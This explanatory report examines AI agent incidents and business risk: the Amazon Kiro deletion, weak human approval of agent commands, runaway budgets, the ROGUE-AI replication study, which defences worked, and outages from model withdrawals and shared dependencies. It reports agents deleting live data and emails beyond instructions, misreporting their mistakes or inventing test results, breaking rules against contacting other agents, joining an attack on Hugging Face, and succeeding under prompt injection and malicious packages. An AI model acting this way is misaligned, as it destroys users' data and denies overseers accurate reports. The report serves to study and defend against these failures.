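Large companies with experienced engineers have had similar problems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS.

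Amazon disputed the story in a post that GeekWire identifies as *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It confirmed an interruption but blamed user error, saying somebody had configured a role with the wrong permissions. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

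Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which they normally would. They also described an earlier outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its post, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

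The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose it to solve the problem. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same. Whether the agent's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often engineers in that situation would delete a live environment, and Amazon's reply gives no figures on that. For a risk assessment, the remedy matters more than the cause, and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

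Amazon took a similar step after its retail website failed several times in March 2026. One failure blocked checkout and account pages for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI-written code hadn't caused it.

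### How carefully people approve agents' actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that people don't read requests closely, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval. The company's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

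Testers also became less attentive with use, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check in Anthropic's auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those 116. Having a tired reviewer look at the commands that passed the automatic check would therefore have helped very little. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the study environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruptions.

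*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

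When software practitioners do examine an agent's request, they tend to look at only part of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of participants checked which file the request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or the title. Being careful in general doesn't seem to solve this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, and its sample doesn't represent all developers.

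People examine plans much more critically than individual actions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent submits before starting work, and 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A plan usually describes the intended result in ordinary language, and it arrives once, before the user is busy with something else. The difference suggests that people will push back when they can see what they are agreeing to. Some rejections are probably about design rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful actions people catch.

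Approval is therefore most useful for a few irreversible actions, where the request can state the consequence ("this deletes the live database and its backups"). A person also has to give the approval. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. Crane also suggests sending a message to the owner's phone, which is safer as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

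Companies increasingly use a second model to review an agent's actions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked an internal agent from stopping processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs), which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. But the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

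### Loops that use up money or capacity

An agent can also stop a service without deleting anything. If a tool keeps returning the same error, the agent may retry for hours. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports about 21 software frameworks. Retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases show that overruns recur in independently built systems, but not how common they are, because Khan looked specifically for overruns.

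The cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the total number of tokens sent after *n* steps is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1)

Ten steps use 110,000 tokens and a hundred steps use 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, one agent's cost rises from 33 cents to about $30, and a company may run thousands of agents. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to an agent that many people run on their own computers, warns that costs can exceed a budget by several orders of magnitude within hours or minutes.

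A spending limit prevents the large bill but can itself cause an outage. Suppose the retailer's agents share one account with a monthly limit. An agent that compiles sales reports gets stuck overnight and uses up the money, and in the morning the customer service agent can't answer anyone. Limits on requests per minute have the same effect if the agents share them. The retailer can avoid this by giving each task its own limit, well below the account's.

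*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea within a single task. Each part of the task gets a fixed allowance of tokens, and all retries draw on one shared reserve that the agent can't refill. The design is meant to stop attackers who try to exhaust a system, but it also limits accidental loops.

Budgets are harder to enforce when an agent hands work to others. If five sub-agents each check a shared $10 budget before any of them has recorded its spending, each finds $10 available and together they can spend $50. Khan found this fault in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it. The unprotected program exceeded its budget in all 30 trials, while three versions that coordinated their spending never did. Even a correct counter can fail with models that write long hidden reasoning before they answer, because providers charge for that text but the usual output cap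 doesn't limit it. For those models, Khan recommends setting limits with the provider and using the program's own budget only as a second defence.

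## How often do agents cause harm, and what are the causes?

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause harm. Researchers can count the failures that become public, but nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Public reports are better evidence of causes than of frequency, and researchers have begun to test those causes in experiments.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. It collected reports of real incidents, rebuilt many offline and ran current models through them to see whether the damage would happen again. The system is called ROGUE-AI.

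### Harm with and without an attacker

ROGUE-AI is a chain of AI agents, with ordinary code and occasionally a person checking their work. Search agents looked for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and found 253. Other agents then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 records, corrected 76 (usually a number, a date or the name of a model) and couldn't confirm seven. The other two conflicted with their sources. In one, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

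That left 244 verified incidents. In 199 of them, an action the agent chose caused the harm and the researchers could test the incident without training a model. Of these, 72 harmed somebody in the real world, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. Most often the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases), such as a live database instead of a test copy, or took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm (21 cases). Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers showed to work on real products. Published attacks are therefore a poor guide to the damage companies have suffered so far.

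Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in their Agent Incident Registry, which separates realised harm (damage that a real party suffered) from demonstrated attacks. Of its 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or vulnerabilities reported to vendors, and only five of these involved realised harm. The other 202 are real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, and 179 of these involved realised harm.

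But failures without an attacker are less common in the registry. Of its 81 cases in which a system built on generative AI acted and caused real harm, only 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI. Part of the difference is probably because ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counts attack campaigns described in threat reports separately. Failures without an attacker are common in both collections, but whether they are the majority depends on which cases the compilers include.

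### What the damage looks like

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers a narrower kind of harm in more detail. Of its 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed damage to files and 49 describe demonstrated attacks. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. Where the outcome is known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. Another 29% took substantial work to repair.

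Agents also often failed to report their own mistakes, so a company that relies on them to do so will miss most mistakes. In cases where the agent's reaction is known, 68% of agents continued without acknowledging the mistake and 11% gave a false account of it, for example by inventing test results.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest collection of incidents, with 695 from two public databases sorted into 12 kinds of failure between AI systems and people. It uses the word "agent" loosely. In 453 of the incidents a person took part at every step, and many involve chatbots, including one that invented newspaper articles. We can therefore learn little from the total about agents that act on their own.

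All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but people's ability to intervene differed. In 60 cases somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the system or take over and failed. For example, a director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails and used a phone to send it repeated commands to stop. The agent had deleted more than 200 by the time the director reached a computer and ended the program.

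That agent had been told only to suggest deletions, but it lost the instruction when it compacted its context (shortened a long conversation so that the model could keep working). The study of file damage found 28 reports of instructions lost this way. A more obedient model wouldn't help, because the model no longer receives the instruction.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a cause

Incident reports usually include a claim about the cause. In the Replit case, the claim is that the agent deleted live data because its development work shared a database with the live site. ROGUE-AI tests this claim by building two versions of the situation with invented data. In the incident version, the project's automated tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work erases the records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. The task and tools are the same in both versions,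 so the agent has the same reason to run the tests.

The researchers write the effect of the hazard on a model *M* as:

τ(*M*) = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(not *H*)]

Here *h* is the harm and *H* is the hazard that the report identifies as its cause. The effect is the probability of harm with the hazard minus the probability without it. The "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. Comparing companies that have the hazard with companies that don't would be misleading, because companies that let agents near live data may be careless in other ways too. Across all replications, the model GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (17.9%) and 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points.

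The comparison works only if the two versions differ in nothing else, so code checks their files, tools and prompts for other differences. A scripted agent that behaves recklessly must cause harm in the incident version and none in the control. Another check, by a model from a different company than the builder's, confirms that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard. Builders may not add any pressure or hints that the report lacks. After each run, code inspects the files, payments and sent messages to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be misleading. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

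### How often current models repeated the harm

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The table shows the percentage of runs with the hazard that ended in harm.

| Model | All replications | No attacker | Prompt injection and similar | Malicious tool or package |
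|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, a result that Wang, Alam and colleagues emphasise. But malicious tools and packages, which users had asked the agents to install, caused the most harm of all, and across all types of attack combined, three of the five models did more harm under attack than without one. The prompt injection result therefore doesn't show that attackers matter less.

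The low figures for prompt injection do not mean that developers have solved it, because they come from fixed attacks. The five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs on twelve published exploits such as EchoLeak, but the attacker that Gray Swan trained against Claude Fable 5.1 did far better by adapting to its target.

The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89% of the 108 replications, includes cases that reproduced only after the researchers changed the model or the setup. The five models initially caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. The researchers later reproduced 39 of the other 51. For 23 of these, they only had to use older or weaker models, so current models may have stopped making those mistakes. The other 16 took further changes, such as allowing more steps or adding a product detail missing from the incident report. The researchers never reproduced the remaining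 12, which include EchoLeak and one version of the Kiro deletion at Amazon. For most of these, the incident report lacks detail about what led up to the harmful step.

Harm rates depended much more on the agent's situation than on its model. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. In the Replit replication, however, the five models together erased the live records in about half of their runs, while GPT-5.6-luna never did, even in 60 additional runs. Newer models may cause less harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

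The results are stable when the researchers repeat the same test. They ran 15 replications 30 more times with GPT-5.6-luna, and those that had caused harm did so again, while the rest stayed harmless. The results are less stable when someone rebuilds the test from scratch. A second AI builder recreated 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first builds. The two sets had similar overall harm rates (11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33) but agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

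The replications also use a simplified agent program, which might behave differently from a commercial product. To check this, the researchers ran two products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, through ten replications of destructive actions, with approval requests switched off. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, about as often as the same models did in the simplified program. All the harm occurred in one replication, in which some of the user's documents were stored in iCloud and the computer held only empty placeholders for them. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

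### Why a warning about the hazard helped

The agents in these tests were mostly trying to do what the user had asked. A judge model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. In all 164, the agent acted without first mentioning the hazard in its own text.

The researchers therefore tried giving agents the missing information. They took the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most often and reran them with one change at a time. Some changes were notes that appeared after each tool result. In the Replit replication, for example, the full warning was that the tests would delete the live database.

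| Change | Harmful runs, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| Note naming the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

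The neutral note had almost no effect, so the content of the warning, rather than the interruption itself, must have made agents more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58% of runs when the note gave only the fact, and in 1 of 40 when it also named the consequence.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped 208 harmful runs just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, with one edit at a time. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 runs. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 of the 208 runs, the model had seen the hazard and went ahead whatever the researchers changed, so better information will not help much in those cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of the 42.

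Whoever wrote these warnings already knew about the hazard, and a company that knows its tests erase the live database should change the tests. Warnings are more useful where software can detect the danger itself, for example if a deletion command can check whether its target is a live system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system built on a similar idea, which shows an agent what each command actually changed and lets the agent undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the system held the changes for the user to review in the other 3.

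### Which defences worked

About half of the replications also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, the researchers wrote an adapted version of the test that reached the same harmful result in a different form. The table adds up the runs of all five models.

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs in the adapted tests |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated user confirms actions | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
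| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Checks on tools, such as limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Confirmation looks perfect here partly because the simulated user approved only actions that the task asked for, whereas most of the people in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The result therefore supports confirmation only when the person confirming understands the request. Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without any defence.

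Data-flow tracking, which restricts where information may go according to its source, held up best against adapted tests. Checks on tools often failed because they were based on the form of an action. One check, for instance, blocked pages that a website had listed as off limits to automated visitors. When the adapted test put the data on an unlisted page, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

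How well a check works depends on what it covers. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the text.

Written rules again often failed to stop agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a shared message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ROGUE-AI recreated only the first step, using 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When their configuration listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents used it to ask for the key. When it listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, a rule forbade messages to other agents, but 39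 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The prompt in that run also mentioned a score, which may have added some pressure and doesn't appear in the original reports.

### What the counts can't show

ROGUE-AI's collection contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker increased only from 50 to 59 between the same periods. Agents may have become more dangerous, but the count would also rise if people used agents more or reported failures more often.

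Use and disclosure both increased. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Developers also began publishing more about their own tests. By subtraction, about 27 of ROGUE-AI's 90 incidents without an attacker come from developers' evaluations rather than from customers' use. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first incident reports under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

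Counts for recent months will also be too low. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. The public total may also be a small fraction of the incidents developers know about. METR, which evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Meanwhile, *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of those episodes may have harmed nobody.

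The way researchers search for incidents also affects the totals. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 database entries that their search had passed over, and 23 belonged in the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 such entries, they missed roughly 230 incidents. In the Agent Incident Registry, 24% of the records in which a generative system acted involve real harm, but the figure rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 205 come from GitHub, so they mostly describe what happens to programmers.

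A percentage can also have the wrong denominator. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, identified 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools, or 3.3%. People presumably wrote most of those issues because something had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't measure the share of tasks that end in harm. Rankings of vendors have the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of ROGUE-AI's incidents and Microsoft's in 11, but companies differ in how many people use their agents and how much they disclose.

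ROGUE-AI's 18% to 33% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because the researchers placed a hazard in every one of those runs and chose hazards that had already caused harm or let an attack succeed. For everyday work, the calculation would be:

harm per run = (share of runs with a hazard × harm rate with it) + (share without × harm rate without)

Suppose agents cause harm in 25% of runs that contain a hazard, ignoring any harm in other runs. If one run in 1,000 contains a hazard, one in 4,000 ends in harm. If one run in 20 contains a hazard, one in 80 ends in harm. The overall harm rate therefore depends as much on the share of runs that contain a hazard as on the model, and nobody has measured that share.

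### What would give a true rate

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) plants hazards in test environments and records separately how often the relevant text reached the agent and how often the failure then occurred. Without that distinction, an agent that never opened the dangerous file looks as safe as one that read it and avoided the failure.

Anthropic has some of the real-use data needed to calculate how often agents cause harm. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) by its business customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, which would be about 8,000 calls. A model judged which calls were irreversible, and the data don't show whether any harm followed. Anthropic also can't reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same run, though it can for its own coding agent.

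Measuring a true incident rate would require choosing a random sample of runs before anybody knew how they ended, then checking the affected systems for lost, altered or disclosed data. Complaints alone wouldn't be enough, because in the study of file damage 10% of users noticed the harm only later and another 8% stayed unaware. Each record should include the agent's permissions, the number of actions since a person was last involved, and whether anyone could undo the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that the two big incident databases don't record how autonomous an agent was or whether the harm was reversible.

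Measuring how often agents cause harm would require a large sample. Wang, Alam and colleagues calculate that 15 harmless runs in a row are still consistent with a harm rate as high as about 20%. By the same method, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 38,000 harmless runs. Developers and their customers would also have to combine their records, because the developer sees the agent's requests but often only the customer knows whether a deleted table mattered.

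To decide whether to use an agent at all, an organization also needs to know how often people cause the same harm when they do the same work with the same permissions. Amazon did not publish that rate for the Kiro outage.

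## How can AI interrupt a business when no agent has made a mistake?

An agent that makes no mistakes still stops working if the company supplying its model withdraws it or has an outage. AI can also disrupt organisations that use no agents. AI models now find security flaws in ordinary software faster than engineers can safely fix them, and a hurried fix can take down a working system.

### Losing a model overnight

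On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which limit the technology that can go to foreign countries and people. Access returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government is now, in practice, licensing AI models.

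Customers were without the two models for 19 days, although nothing had broken. Spare servers at Anthropic wouldn't have helped. A government order has no clear place among NIST's four types of threat source, so an assessor could easily have missed this risk.

A business that loses a model in this way can switch to another model, have people do the work, or wait. Waiting is hard to plan for when nobody knows how long the withdrawal will last. Switching can require changes to instructions and tools, because those that work well with one model may work badly with another.

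Switching models also changes the risks, because models differ in the mistakes they make and in how well they resist prompt injection. A business that switches in a hurry therefore runs an agent whose failures it hasn't measured.

Customers face the same problem when a provider retires a model, but with more warning. The provider normally announces a date after which requests to the old model will fail, so customers have time to test a replacement.

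Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. A business may request a model by a general name, which the provider later assigns to a newer version. The provider may also change the filters around a model, or send some requests to a different model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1. After such a change, the retailer's agent might refuse refunds it used to pay. Ordinary uptime monitoring wouldn't detect this, because every request still gets an answer.

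The retailer can ask for a version of the model that won't change, if the provider offers one, and run the same test conversations every week to see whether the answers change. An unchanging version only postpones the problem until the provider retires it.

### The Microsoft outage of 12 November

Outages are a more familiar danger. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The failure also affected Teams, the file services SharePoint and OneDrive, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that researchers had attacked with EchoLeak. It began at 16:20 UTC and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Its severity varied by region and time, and some people had partial access. The outage affected 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft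 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to a defect in Windows that existed only in the configuration Exchange Online used. A July update introduced the defect, which did no harm for four months, until North American use peaked at a time when planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from Teams had moved to the gateway servers that Exchange Online used. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with this combination, but the defect made servers stop responding under the extra load.

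When that happened, the service automatically redistributed traffic. This usually protects a service, because healthy servers take over from a broken one. Here, the extra traffic reached servers with the same defect, and they failed in turn. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that a 14% reduction in gateway capacity helped set off this cascade, and that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding.

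Microsoft's explanation does not involve a fault in the language model behind Copilot. An assistant also depends on the services that supply its emails and files, and it becomes much less useful when any of them fails.

The affected services also included Microsoft Defender, a security product, so an outage can weaken a company's protection while also stopping work. If a company uses a second model to review an agent's actions and that model goes offline, the agent must either stop, which makes the outage worse, or continue without review. Developers should decide which before an outage happens, and stopping is safer for any agent that can delete data or spend money.

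### How dependencies add up

Suppose the retailer's agent needs three outside services to pay a refund: a cloud host that is available 99.9% of the time, a model provider at 99.5% and a payment service at 99.5%. Engineers say that such services are in series, because the agent can finish the job only when all of them work. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of the three:

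0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.989

The agent is available about 98.9% of the time, so the retailer can lose it for about 96 hours, or four days, a year even when every supplier meets its target. On their own, the three services would be down for 9, 44 and 44 hours a year.

This estimate assumes that the services fail independently. The total would still be about 96 hours if no two services ever failed at the same time, but it would fall to 44 hours if their failures overlapped as much as possible.

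Like annual loss expectancy, the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. The 96 hours might be many short interruptions that customers barely notice, or one four-day outage just before Christmas. A single outage as long as Microsoft's takes up 0.27% of a year, more than half the downtime a 99.5% target allows. A business that depended entirely on one of Anthropic's withdrawn models would have had at most 94.8% availability in 2026, however reliable the servers were for the rest of the year.

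### Backups that fail together

The retailer can add a second model to use when the first is down. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the year, or 13 minutes. The agent's total downtime then falls from 96 hours to about 53, most of it from the payment service.

The first estimate of downtime with a backup depends heavily on the assumption that the two models fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from causes that also stop the other, both will be down at the same time for about 4.6 hours a year, roughly twenty times as long as the first estimate. Microsoft's gateway servers were supposed to back each other up, but a shared defect made them fail together.

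Common causes can be hard to find because they are often a step or two away from the product the retailer buys. Two AI products with different names may use the same model, and two model providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Even providers with nothing technical in common can answer to the same government. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, in the same year that Anthropic had to withdraw its models. A second American provider is therefore only a partial backup for a business worried about American export controls.

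The danger grows when many firms use the same model provider. Suppose 200 retailers each lose 44 hours a year to outages at their model provider. If they use many different providers, the outages mostly fall on different days, and a customer who can't get help from one shop can buy from another. If they all use the same provider, all 200 lose their agents at the same time. Each retailer has 44 hours of downtime a year in both cases, so its own risk assessment would look the same, and only an assessment of the whole industry would show the difference.

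When the shared provider fails, the retailers may also try to switch to the same few alternatives at once, and those providers may not have enough capacity. A shared model can make the same error at every company that uses it. If an update makes it misread European dates, for example, hundreds of companies might refuse valid refunds on the same day, even though no service is down.

### What a fallback needs

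A second model is a reliable fallback only if the retailer has tested it. The retailer needs an account with another provider, enough capacity for a normal day's traffic, and instructions and tools that work with the second model. It can test all of this by sending the second model a small share of real work throughout the year. Without such tests, the retailer may discover during an outage that the account has an expired payment card or a very low usage limit. The tests should also cover prompt injection and dangerous commands, because a model that answers customers well may still be easier to trick than the first.

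People will have to do some of the work during the outage. They need permission to look up orders and pay refunds, and written procedures for both that they can still open. A company that kept its emergency plan in SharePoint and its phone list in Outlook could have lost access to both on 12 November.

The number of trained staff limits how much of the agent's work people can take over. Suppose the agent answers 400 messages a day, and the retailer has kept two employees who can each answer 60. Without the model, 280 messages would go unanswered each day. After 19 days, the length of the Anthropic withdrawal, the backlog would be more than 5,300. The retailer could decide in advance to answer reports of fraud and failed payments first and tell everyone else to expect a delay.

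Those employees also have to know how to do the work. People who have only supervised the agent may never have processed a refund by hand, so the retailer has to give them some of the ordinary work even when the agent is running normally. This costs money every year but helps only in an outage, so it is easy to cut from the budget.

How much fallback a business should buy depends on its recovery time objective and, in some industries, on the law. If the retailer can leave refunds for two days, it could wait out an outage like Microsoft's and would need a fallback only for an interruption like the June withdrawal. A hospital that used an agent to check prescriptions would need a substitute within minutes.

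### Six outages in six days

The Microsoft outage was the first of several that alarmed people in the United States and led to questions in Congress. The table lists the causes the operators gave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, notes that Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, each gave an explanation and that none blamed AI.

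| Date in November 2026 | Operator | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams, Copilot and other services, for almost 24 hours | A defect from a July update, exposed by heavy load and reduced capacity |
| Friday 13 | FAA | Radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of 22 control centres | A flood of data that destabilised old equipment |
| Monday 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug in a hardware system on the bank's own premises |
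| Monday 16 | United Airlines | An internal system, which delayed departures | An internal system outage |
| Tuesday 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare and other services | An internal update |
| Tuesday 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSANet, its internal network for classified information | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The FAA grounded flights across the country for several hours. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. It delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

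The explanation became more exact over the next two and a half weeks. The day after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy pointed to work by a contractor, L3Harris, on old equipment at a remote site, as Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. Officials later said L3Harris was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a facility in Arkansas. On 1 December, Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reported L3Harris's finding that two types of router (devices that direct traffic through a network) were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages.

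A fault in Chase's systems slowed payments at other banks. Customers of Bank of America and Citigroup also had trouble, although those banks' own services were working, according to Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. Chase said that other banks were affected only in transactions with it. Zelle, a payment network that many American banks share, was also fully operational, but payments through it were late. The other banks were affected because they depended on Chase, not because they had the same fault, as they would in a common-mode failure.

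### Were hurried security fixes to blame?

Companies fix security flaws by installing patches, which are changes to the software, and they now have many more to install. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

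Stanciuc also describes private talks with Congress. Three people familiar with the talks told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed that week's outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. The sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems, and that the organisations felt they had to hurry because attackers have similar AI tools. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, hadn't independently verified the report.

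Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument in public. Warner said that AI finds flaws in enormous numbers of systems, and that organisations then try to fix them all at once on systems that weren't built for that pace. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner's own statement was more cautious and called the assessment preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that the statement named no individual systems, gave no technical findings and established no common cause.

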